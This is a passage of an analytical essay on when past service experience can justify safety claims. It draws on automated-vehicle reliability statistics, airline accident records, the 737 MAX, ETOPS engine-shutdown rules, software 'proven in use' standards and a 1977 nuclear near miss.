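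Zhao and colleagues calculate by how much, using the conservative Bayesian method and the automated vehicle from their earlier example. The assessor started with 90 per cent confidence in the old version, which has since driven the required 69 million miles without a death. The developer releases a new version and wants to claim that it is also as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one needs no new miles. An assessor who is 99 per cent confident of this needs about 19 million new miles without a death, and one who is 80 per cent confident needs around 170 million.

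The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed with no earlier record, because the assessor had strong direct evidence about the old version's design but has only the belief that the new one is probably no worse. In the worst case that fits this belief, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The old miles do not rule out that case. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the assessor who is 80 per cent confident needs at least 160 million new miles, however long the old record is. An assessor who would be equally confident in the new design on its own merits would do better to ignore the old record.

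A longer record for the old version can increase the amount of new driving required. At 99 per cent confidence, about 93 million old miles are enough to make new ones unnecessary, but beyond about 14 billion the assessor needs new miles again. So many miles without a death would suggest that the old version was far safer than its designers intended, which makes it more likely that the new version is less safe.

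### From winter driving to summer driving

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies the same idea to a vehicle that stays the same while its surroundings change. The vehicle has driven in a city during autumn and winter, and the developer wants to claim that it fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 during spring and summer. A scenario, the paper's unit of driving, is a sequence of traffic situations.

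For summer and winter separately, the assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. These numbers are illustrative.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate a worst-case confidence of 0.844 in the claim after 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 0.899. Further winter driving adds little, because confidence approaches a limit that depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

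Those confidence figures seem somewhat too high. All three beliefs are compatible with an 80 per cent chance that the summer failure probability is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20 per cent chance that it is just above one in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, this case gives a confidence of 0.827, so the worst-case confidence can be no higher. A similar check that includes the winter record gives at most 0.847, so the winter driving adds about two percentage points, compared with more than five in the paper. On either set of figures, an old record contributes something, but much less per scenario than a new one.

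The two percentages are not enough to support the belief that summer is no worse. They show that the vehicle will meet fewer situations that somebody has classed as adverse, but it may fail in situations that nobody has classed that way. Crediting earlier experience after a software update would be harder still, since weather statistics don't measure its effects, and the paper leaves updates to future work.

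### How the credit goes wrong

Some repairs introduce new faults. In Bishop and Bloomfield's experiment, one such fault caused a failure much sooner than their bound predicted. They argue that a fault like this makes little difference in the long run, because the same bound applies to it from the day of the repair. But it can make a large difference at first. In the example with 100 faults and a million hours, a single fault introduced 1,000 hours ago could contribute ten times as much to the failure rate as the bound allows for all the original faults together.

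An assessor can look for signs that repairs are not making the system more reliable. One sign is failures soon after a repair, especially in the functions that engineers altered. Another is a failure rate that stops improving while engineers keep finding new kinds of failure, which the National Research Council calls disturbing. If the same failure returns after a repair, engineers probably misdiagnosed it. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that their bound on the failure rate is *d* times higher if each fault has to cause *d* failures before anyone fixes it.

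Extrapolation goes wrong when the failure trend changes after the data end, as it does in Crow's own example of 56 failures, which Jones re-examines. The first five failures occurred within 18 units of test time. A power law fitted to those five predicts about 17 failures in the first 365 units, but the system had 50. The warning sign is that each new batch of failures comes faster than the fitted curve predicts, and the exponent β rises with each new estimate. The National Research Council accepts growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It does not support using them for forecasts without thorough validation, which it expects would usually show that they cannot predict reliability beyond the very near future.

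When the operational profile shifts, reliability may fall even though the design has improved. The National Research Council gives the example of engineers fixing faults in cold conditions and then testing in hot ones. Bishop and Bloomfield saw a similar effect in the telephone switches, whose time between failures seemed to drop when companies installed them at new sites. The typical sign of such a shift is a jump in the failure rate that coincides with new users, places or tasks. A sudden improvement is also suspect, because the system may have moved to easier conditions.

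Sometimes an accident is the first sign that a system's inputs have changed. In a mailing-list exchange on software that is "proven in use", Leveson cited the Ariane 5 rocket as proof that successful running hours do not justify a claim of safety. Ladkin replied that the method was sound and that Ariane broke one of its conditions, because the software received inputs that had no overlap with those in its earlier use. Both positions support comparing the new inputs with the old ones before relying on the record. Bishop (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, added that a radically different usage profile can increase the failure rate massively. He wrote that the rate can be fairly insensitive even to drastic changes in use if testers deliberately exercise all parts of a program evenly. Ordinary operation doesn't provide such even coverage, though use in many different settings comes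 closer to it.

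## What service experience did for airline safety

Airliners have run for longer and in more settings than almost any other machine that can kill hundreds of people at once, and people who trust operating experience usually cite them first.

### The fall in accident rates

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers large Western-built jets from 1959 to 2025. These jets had 2,219 accidents, 645 of them fatal, in 998 million departures. Boeing's regional rates imply that about 285 million of those departures took place in the last ten years, with 31 fatal accidents. That is 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.86 across all earlier years. The rate was higher still for first-generation jets such as the Comet and the Boeing 707, which had 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights in the ten years to about 1981, according to Airbus'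 *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

Accident figures for a single year depend heavily on what people count. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, includes propeller aircraft and reports 85 accidents in 2025 (2.2 per million departures), four of them fatal (0.11 per million). The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), uses different criteria and reports 51 accidents (1.32 per million flights), eight of them fatal. IATA counts 394 deaths on board. Boeing counts 67, mainly because it leaves out Air India Flight 171, in which 241 people on board died, until the official investigation determines what kind of accident it was.

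Accident figures also vary by chance from year to year. ICAO (2025) reported that its accident rate rose from 1.87 in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. The rate then fell again. IATA's average is six fatal accidents a year, which is so few that chance alone would usually put a single year's count anywhere from two to eleven.

The total accident rate has changed little in recent years. IATA (2026) gives an average of 1.31 accidents per million flights for the last ten years and 1.27 for the last five. But fatal accidents have become rarer, from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Inflation hides some of the improvement in the total rate. IATA counts an event as an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million, and it has not raised that threshold since 2005, so less severe damage now counts.

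These series show that flying became much safer per departure, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning from experience, because almost everything else about flying changed as experience accumulated. Airbus credits technology, regulation, training and safety culture. *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* (Cosgrove, 1994) adds better weather forecasts, navigational aids, air traffic control and maintenance.

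### Downer's argument

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer argues that experience accounts for the last and hardest part of the improvement in airline safety. To claim that a system fails at most once in 10,000 hours, engineers need to know how it behaves in every condition likely to arise in that time. They learn this from theories, tests and models, all of which simplify the world. Each tenfold increase in the number of hours brings in conditions ten times rarer, so a claim about a billion hours depends on combinations of circumstances that nobody has thought to test. Downer considers analysis and regulatory oversight vital, but thinks they stop being useful well short of the reliability airliners need.

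Airliners nevertheless seem to have achieved it, so Downer looks for another cause. Engineers calculated and measured what they could, then spent decades studying failures and close calls to find what their tests had missed. This was expensive, and companies had to be willing to accept findings of fault. They also had to keep their designs stable, which meant delaying or giving up new materials and architectures that promised a competitive advantage. Regulators could not fully enforce these practices, since no rule can define exactly when a modification is "light". They have, however, written some rules around service history, such as those for twin-engine jets flying far from an airport. Downer does not think every industry can copy the method, and he particularly doubts that the nuclear industry can do so for reactors.

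Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which he examines in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). In April 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off the Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the aircraft. Boeing had divided the fuselage skin into ten-inch panels bounded by straps that were supposed to stop a tear from spreading, and the design tolerated cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around rivets, but they believed these grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. On Flight 243 many barely visible cracks lay in a line and suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches.

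Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a well-founded belief that was wrong. He contrasts it with sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults happen to combine. Engineers learn little from a normal accident, because the same coincidence will probably never recur and they already knew that individual faults, such as a stuck valve, occur. They do learn from an epistemic accident, which is likely to recur until they correct the belief that caused it. Downer expects more epistemic accidents in highly innovative designs.

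The official investigators, by contrast, gave the probable cause of the Flight 243 accident as the airline's failure to detect the damage during maintenance. Cosgrove adds that the aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than any other 737, and was well past the life its designers had anticipated. On this reading, the airline had taken the aircraft outside the conditions that the designers' evidence covered. But inspections were a sufficient safeguard only if cracks grew slowly, and the straps failed to do what they were there to do, so Downer seems right that the accident exposed a gap in engineering knowledge. The industry acted as if it had, dropping the principle that an aircraft can fly indefinitely if inspectors check it properly and beginning to encourage periodic replacement of parts.

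### How far the record supports him

Downer says the accident record implies that critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures. Boeing attributes five fatal accidents in the last ten years to the failure of an engine, system or component, and a 737 MAX crash listed in another category brings the total to six. Jets flew about 675 million hours in that time, assuming the 2025 average of 2.4 hours per flight, so there was one such accident per 110 million hours. If those failures were spread evenly across nine critical systems, each system would average about a billion hours between failures. Airliners have many more than nine critical systems, so Downer's figure is plausible for individual systems, though not for whole aircraft.

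Showing that experience produced this reliability is harder. Manufacturers have never relied on experience alone. Cosgrove says their failure analysis has to meet the one-in-a-billion target before certification, new materials go through exhaustive tests, and new designs go through ground and flight trials. No airline has flown a fleet without this work, so nobody can compare safety records with and without it.

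The analysis also draws heavily on experience. Cosgrove says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, developed its rules over 50 years from commercial and military service data. The Comet, the first jet airliner, had several catastrophic accidents, and the designers of the 707 and the Douglas DC-8 learned from them and built in fail-safe features. An engineer who met the later rules was using lessons from the earlier crashes, even before the new aircraft had flown.

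Airbus reports that the newest generation of jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in the ten years to 2025, compared with 0.14 for the previous generation. Both generations flew in the same years and mostly in the same airspace, so better air traffic control cannot explain much of the difference. Airbus attributes it to computers that stop pilots from taking the aircraft outside safe limits, which it credits with a 91 per cent lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control. The newest generation had made more than 257 million flights by the end of 2023, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Airbus aircraft made 79 per cent of the generation's flights in 2025, so the company is largely assessing its own products. It also places the 737 MAX in the older generation, whose accident rate therefore includes both MAX crashes. Service experience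 also contributed to the improvement, because engineers worked on loss of control after accident records had shown how many people it killed.

Other evidence suggests that operations matter at least as much as design. Over the last five years, IATA recorded 5.37 accidents per million flights for African airlines' jets and 0.14 for North Asian airlines' jets. Airlines in both regions buy from the same few manufacturers, so both can benefit from what the manufacturers have learned. Differences in maintenance, training, runways, oversight and fleet age must account for most of the nearly fortyfold gap.

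The Boeing 737 offers a rough test of Downer's claim about small design steps, because Boeing has kept the same basic aircraft in production since the 1960s. The table uses Boeing's figures for each variant's whole service life to the end of 2025.

| 737 variant | Aircraft destroyed or written off | Of these, accidents with deaths | Accidents with deaths per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
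| -100 and -200 | 103 | 51 | 0.87 |
| -300 to -500 | 68 | 21 | 0.27 |
| -600 to -900 | 23 | 11 | 0.08 |
| MAX | 2 | 2 | 0.27 |

The rate fell by roughly a factor of three with each of the first two updates, as Downer would expect. Later variants also flew in safer decades, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the design stable. The rate rose again with the MAX, even though most of its departures came after Boeing had repaired it.

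On balance, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Downer's. Experience revealed dangerous faults that analysis had missed, and much of the analysis that now prevents accidents exists because of earlier accidents. Nobody has measured how much of the fall in accidents this explains.

### How the industry learns

Accident investigation is the oldest part of the system. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the state where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it. The purpose is to prevent further accidents rather than to assign blame, which makes it easier for companies and crews to cooperate. But for investigations from 2019 to 2023, IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the reports as the convention requires. The figure was 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19 per cent in Africa, which also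 has the highest accident rate.

Findings then have to reach aircraft already in service. Cosgrove describes how airlines report mechanical trouble to the manufacturer's field representatives, including faults that only cause a delay. The manufacturer changes the design of new aircraft and issues a service bulletin telling owners how to change existing ones. If the problem affects flight safety, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes the change mandatory, so one aircraft's failure can lead to repairs on every aircraft of the same type.

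Mechanical reports miss most human errors, which crews have reasons to hide. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report promptly. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often an error occurs.

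Routine flight-data analysis finds some of the events that crews didn't notice or chose not to report. Airlines collect data from ordinary flights and use software to search it for deviations, such as an approach that was too fast or a landing that was too hard. Because the data also covers flights on which nothing went wrong, an airline can calculate how often a precursor occurs and whether a change in training has made it rarer.

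The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of US government and industry formed in the late 1990s, uses these sources to choose what to fix. It assigns each fatal accident to one principal category, such as loss of control or flying a working aircraft into the ground, and works on the categories that kill the most people. Boeing says that CAST uses the same categories to check whether its safety measures are working. CAST reports that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. IATA defines fatality risk by the share of people on board who die, regardless of the size of the aircraft. The fall was real, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and airlines were replacing old jets and installing terrain-warning equipment over the same years. Some of that equipment resulted from CAST's work or similar analysis, so CAST's own contribution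 is probably impossible to separate.

Assigning each accident to a single category can also hide a shared cause. The two 737 MAX crashes resulted from the same faulty system. Boeing's tables list the Ethiopian crash under system failure, but they show no fatal accidents in that category for the Asia-Pacific region, where the other crash happened. The other crash must be in a different category, presumably loss of control.

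Sometimes an organisation has warnings and does not act on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years. The records were available to the FAA before the collision, but it had not closed the helicopter route.

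### The 737 MAX

The MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly if that sensor gave a false reading. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful as originally designed.

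The FAA certified the MAX as a modification of an existing type. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly it without simulator training, and left MCAS out of their manuals. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and use a procedure they knew from older 737s. In effect, Boeing relied on the earlier aircraft's record instead of testing how real crews would react. That record contained no flights with MCAS, so it could not show whether the assumption was true. As with Zhao and colleagues' automated vehicle, the old record counted as evidence for the new version only if the changes had not made it less safe.

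Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The same aircraft had the same fault on a flight the day before, when an off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. That crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Their report mentioned neither the continuous stall warning nor that they had switched off the motor, so the airline's engineers did not learn before the crash how serious the event was, although it was a nearly perfect precursor.

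About a week after the crash, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots of the existing procedure, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if nobody corrected the flaw, it would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. It assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A US House committee published the estimate in December 2019.

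The decision looks less reckless if the FAA's estimate was right. Fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft were in service, and the repair was supposed to take months. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in the four and a half months after the first was only about 1 per cent. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. It is much more likely that the estimate was too low, and that crews coped less well than the FAA had assumed, than that a 1 per cent chance came up. The main evidence on how crews coped was one flight that had landed with the help of an extra pilot and one that had crashed.

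Other countries grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare readings from two sensors and limited how often the software could act. The FAA also required MAX pilots to train in a simulator.

Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, so he does not count them as epistemic accidents. Engineers did not need a billion hours of flying to consider what would happen if one sensor failed. He sees the same decline in a January 2024 accident, when a door plug blew out of a MAX, apparently because someone had left out bolts. He admits the sample is small, but suspects that a company making such ordinary mistakes has also stopped making the costly, cautious choices its record depended on. If he is right, a manufacturer's good record is weaker evidence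 that its new aircraft are safe once the people and habits that produced the record have gone.

### What the fleet supplied

By the end of 2025, jets had flown 1,969 million hours. A fault that shows up once in ten million flights would have appeared about three times in 2025. The flights differed in weather, crew, airport, maintenance and aircraft age, so each one added some evidence. They were not fully independent, because aircraft of the same type share design faults. But even the flaw in the 737 MAX's MCAS software needed a faulty sensor to trigger it, so the aircraft didn't all crash at once. Regulators had time to ground the fleet after the first accident, but they did so only after the second.

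Most failures were partial. In the last ten years 90 per cent of accidents killed nobody, and since 1959 there have been 527 in which the aircraft was lost but everyone survived. In February 2025 a regional jet landed hard in Toronto and slid along the runway upside down, and all 80 people on board got out. Investigators of such accidents can interview the crew and examine the wreckage. In the Aloha accident they had the torn fuselage to examine because the pilots landed the aircraft.

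The industry also survived its fatal accidents, which have killed more than 30,000 passengers and crew since 1959. No single crash came close to ending air travel. Individual companies were less secure. Cosgrove says that the British aircraft industry never recovered from the Comet accidents, although the Comet had been five years ahead of its competitors. By the time its makers had corrected the fault, Boeing and Douglas had applied the lessons and taken most of the market.

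## Written rules that accept service history in place of proof

Some regulators state in advance how much service history is enough and what it allows. The most developed rule of this kind covers twin-engine airliners that fly far from any airport. If one engine stops over an ocean, the aircraft may have to fly for hours on the other.

### Twin-engine airliners far from land

For many years US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the speed the aircraft can hold on one engine. The FAA made its first exceptions in 1977, for Caribbean routes up to 75 minutes from an airport. The FAA circular *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (June 1985) explained how airlines could get approval to fly farther from an airport. The limit was 120 minutes at first, and a revision in December 1988 raised it to 180. Airlines call this kind of flying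 ETOPS, short for extended operations.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that later replaced the circulars, sets out the conditions. An aircraft first had to meet design requirements, such as three independent electrical generators, and then the FAA reviewed its service record. The world fleet of that combination of airframe and engine normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours, with each engine counted separately. The manufacturer had to list corrections for the causes of in-flight engine shutdowns and other significant failures. Approval to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport required no more than about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and approval for 180 minutes required no more than 0.02, normally after a year of service at 120. Each airline also needed 12 months with the aircraft before flying at 120 minutes, and another 12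 months at that distance before flying at 180.

The FAA did not set the shutdown rates until 1988. According to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal for the later rule, the 1985 circular set no rate and relied on fixing every problem. The FAA kept adding required fixes as new problems appeared, and airlines objected. A fixed rate let the FAA judge whether the fleet was safe enough without having to order a change after each event.

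The 0.05 rate is a temporary allowance. A manufacturer that relies on it must list corrections that should bring the rate down to 0.02. Once all operators have made them, 0.02 becomes the rate to maintain, according to the regulation as reproduced by ARSA (2024), a trade association for repair stations. If a fleet exceeds its rate, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they are responding and can order corrections or withdraw the approval.

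ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, and the FAA reports that the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. Engines were improving anyway, so the rule can't be the only cause.

### From one failed engine to two

The FAA counts shutdowns of a single engine because double shutdowns are too rare to count. It then has to calculate the likelihood of a double shutdown from the single-shutdown count.

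At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, an engine has a 0.00002 chance of stopping in any hour. Suppose a flight lasts seven hours and is always three hours from the nearest airport. The chance that either engine stops during the flight is 2 × 7 × 0.00002, or 0.00028. The chance that the other engine stops during the three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.00028 × 0.00006, or about 1.7 in 100 million flights.

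Supporting that figure directly would take about 180 million flights without a double failure, by the rule of three. The required 250,000 engine-hours amount to about 18,000 such flights, or one ten-thousandth as many, so the figure depends on the assumption that the two failures are independent.

Some of the other assumptions are pessimistic. Aircraft on real routes are not always three hours from an airport, and engines stop more often during take-off and climb than in cruise, where a long diversion would begin. But the shutdown rate is uncertain. A fleet that exactly meets the 0.02 standard over 250,000 engine-hours has had five shutdowns, and the 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate is about 0.042. Because the calculation multiplies two failure probabilities, doubling the rate makes a double failure four times as likely.

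For the same reason, the first step of ETOPS had a higher calculated risk than the second. An engine failure rate of 0.05 with a two-hour diversion gives seven double failures in 100 million flights, about four times the figure for a rate of 0.02 with a three-hour diversion. The list of corrections required at 120 minutes therefore matters for safety.

The FAA used a similar calculation to justify flights beyond 180 minutes. Its risk index is the length of the route times the average distance to an airport times the square of the shutdown rate. Halving the rate to 0.01 allows four times the distance at the same risk, and 0.01 is now the standard for these longer flights. At that rate, a typical airliner has about two shutdowns in its life.

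### When both engines have the same problem

In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic. Mechanics had recently replaced the right engine and fitted a hydraulic line that rubbed against a fuel line and cracked it. The crew saw that the right side was short of fuel and opened a valve to feed it from the left, which sent the left side's fuel out through the leak as well. The engines stopped 13 minutes apart, although the left one had nothing wrong with it. The pilots glided to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived.

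A third engine gives little protection against this kind of failure. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had fitted an oil-system part to each one without its seals.

The FAA says that its index covers only independent failures, and that the biggest threats on long flights are failures with a common cause, failures that lead to others, and running out of fuel. Even a few of these would make the index a poor guide to the total risk. In the seven-hour example, the second engine fails independently after about one shutdown in 17,000. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, losing both would be about 17 times as likely as calculated.

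ETOPS therefore has separate rules against known common causes. For example, an airline should not let the same person work on both engines during one maintenance visit, and it must plan fuel for a diversion. These rules mostly came from earlier incidents, so they protect best against causes that have already occurred.

### The Boeing 777 and tests in place of experience

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service. The aircraft would then have no service record at all. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) accepted five things together as a substitute:

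- Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had required only that the aircraft could survive one.
- It had to show that it had removed the causes of shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft.
- It had to run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and fly a complete aircraft 1,000 times as an airline would.
- The failures in testing had to be no worse, in number or type, than the FAA would expect from aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.
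- Boeing had to report and correct relevant problems, both before approval and in service.

United Airlines, the first customer, carried out 90 of the 1,000 flights, as Norris reported in *Flight International*.

The FAA chose 3,000 flights because 99 per cent of the problems behind shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared by then. This figure is weaker support than it seems, because those aircraft flew in large fleets, and a fault that affects one engine in 50 will probably show up somewhere in a fleet but not on a single test engine.

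Two organisations that commented on the proposal opposed approval without service experience. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and allowing 180 after 20,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 if the engine used new technology. The FAA disagreed. Another objected that no test programme could demonstrate such low shutdown rates with enough confidence. The FAA accepted this and left a numerical rate out of the conditions. Omitting the rate was more honest than setting one nobody could support, but it meant that the FAA approved the 777 on engineers' judgement of each test failure and its repair.

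The 777's engines rarely shut down in flight. None of its three engine types had a shutdown in its first year of service, and their 12-month average shutdown rates peaked at 0.018, 0.021 and 0.016 per 1,000 engine-hours. But the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to revise the tests, reports significant design problems on every engine type after approval. If all the resulting events had ended in a shutdown, the rates would have been much higher. On one engine type, workers left plastic shipping caps in oil lines during a fleet-wide upgrade, and pilots had to shut down two engines in flight about six weeks apart.

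Most of the early engine faults had left traces on the 3,000-flight test engines. Inspectors had recorded these traces as minor deviations, and nobody had to investigate how they might develop. The 1,000-flight test also did not closely resemble ETOPS flying, because only 91 of the flights lasted two hours or more. The FAA's final *Special Conditions* (October 2003) replaced that test with a demonstration that the aircraft could cope with ETOPS conditions.

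### A clean record that was too short

Boeing's next 737 generation followed a compromise between the two routes. It went through most of the 777's extra tests but not the 1,000 flights, and the FAA agreed to consider it after 15,000 engine-hours of service instead of 250,000. The aircraft was developed from a very reliable one and had done well in testing.

The fleet passed 15,000 engine-hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. The first shutdown came on 9 May, at about 30,000 engine-hours, before the FAA had finished its assessment. Five more followed by the end of July. The six shutdowns had three root causes, and the shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.05 limit for 120-minute approval. The FAA delayed approval until the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and a rate of 0.020.

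A calculation could have shown in advance that 15,000 engine-hours without a shutdown would prove little. The 95 per cent upper bound on the shutdown rate would still be 0.2 per 1,000 engine-hours, four times the limit. An engine with the peak rate of 0.085 would have had a 28 per cent chance of running that long without a shutdown.

The FAA concluded that test results can show that a design isn't ready but not that it is. Its current regulation, the *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* appendix on airworthiness, still offers a combined route with a minimum of 15,000 engine-hours. The FAA argues that it does not rely on the hours alone. Boeing's reporting system would have revealed the shutdowns quickly, and the FAA could have ordered repairs or withdrawn approval.

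This is a reasonable defence for engines, because the aircraft can keep flying after one shuts down. Even at the peak rate of 0.085, the chance of two independent failures on a seven-hour flight with a two-hour diversion is about one in five million, so the FAA would have had time to find its mistake. The same defence would be poor for a system whose first failure is catastrophic.

### Software that is "proven in use"

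IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Developers normally justify software by following the methods the standard recommends for its level. For existing software developed another way, they can instead argue that it is "proven in use". Annex D to part 7 of the standard gives guidelines for calculating how much operating experience that argument requires.

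Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets out the failure-free hours for functions that run continuously:

| Level | Chance of failure per hour must be below | Failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence | For 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
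| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million |

For functions that act only on demand, 95 per cent confidence takes from 30 failure-free demands at SIL 1 to 30,000 at SIL 4.

These numbers are easy to misuse. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) reports that assessors meet many developers who want to "put in the numbers" and declare their software good for a given level. In a typical case, a developer has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3, which requires only 30 million.

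Ladkin and Littlewood argue that such hours may not be independent exposures. An operating system keeps information in memory, so what it did an hour ago can affect whether it fails now. If one instead treats everything from start-up to shutdown as a single exposure, its input is the whole sequence of signals the system received. Hardly any sequence will ever occur twice, so nobody could show that future use will match past use. Ladkin notes that Annex D nevertheless describes its method as particularly suitable for operating systems.

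The method works better for a protection system that returns to the same initial state after every demand. Developers still have to show that they detected and recorded all failures, including any hidden by another failure, and that nothing outside the log influenced the results. In one assessment, a developer insisted that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

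Ladkin and Littlewood also require the future mix of inputs to be identical to the past one. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. If a new user occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail repeatedly, even though the old record is clean and the other inputs match. The example is convincing, but a modest claim does not need so strict a condition. If at most one demand in 10,000 falls outside the old profile, and the rest follow it, the novel demands can add at most one failure per 10,000 demands. That may be acceptable at SIL 2, where the limit is one in 100, but it would equal the whole limit at SIL 4. To make this argument, the developer needs a log of the old inputs, not just a count of hours.

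DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, lets developers propose "product service history" for some certification credit. They must justify the length of the record and show that the software was stable and under version control, that the earlier operating environment is relevant, and that problem reporting was effective. They must also account for errors found in service and the effect of any modifications. The standard sets no number of hours, which avoids the false precision of a table but makes the outcome depend heavily on what an individual authority will accept.

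### Conditions an assessor can apply

ETOPS and both software standards make credit depend on the following:

- The record belongs to an identified version, and someone has justified each difference from the version now seeking approval.
- Past use resembles intended use closely enough for the claim. An assessor should see data on both.
- Failure reports are complete, including failures that caused no harm.
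- The record is long enough to support the claimed rate. Its length should be in units, such as flights or demands, whose outcomes are plausibly independent.

ETOPS adds conditions that suit systems whose smaller failures are survivable:

- Assessors count a lesser failure that happens often enough to measure, then argue separately from that failure to the catastrophe.
- Engineers look for common causes directly, because a low rate of single failures says nothing about them.
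- The manufacturer corrects the cause of each failure where it can, even if the overall rate is acceptable.
- The record earns one limited extension at a time, and the regulator can take it back if later experience is worse.

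## Learning from near misses in nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Like double engine failures on airliners, core melts (accidents in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts) are too rare for anyone to learn much from counting them. The nuclear industry therefore studies precursors, or near misses. It set up most of its systems for doing this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which began almost exactly like a near miss at another plant 18 months earlier.

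### A relief valve in Ohio

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, then about six months old, was running at 9.5 per cent power when a false signal disrupted the supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stayed open, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that a relay was missing from the valve's control circuit. By the NRC's account, the pressure dropped from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch over about 21 minutes.

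Emergency pumps started injecting water to replace what was escaping. The operators turned them off because the gauge showed the pressuriser filling up, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. The gauge was accurate, but the reactor was still losing water. As the pressure fell, the water around the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. After about 20 minutes the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, realised what was happening. The crew closed a backup valve and restarted the pumps, and the core was unharmed.

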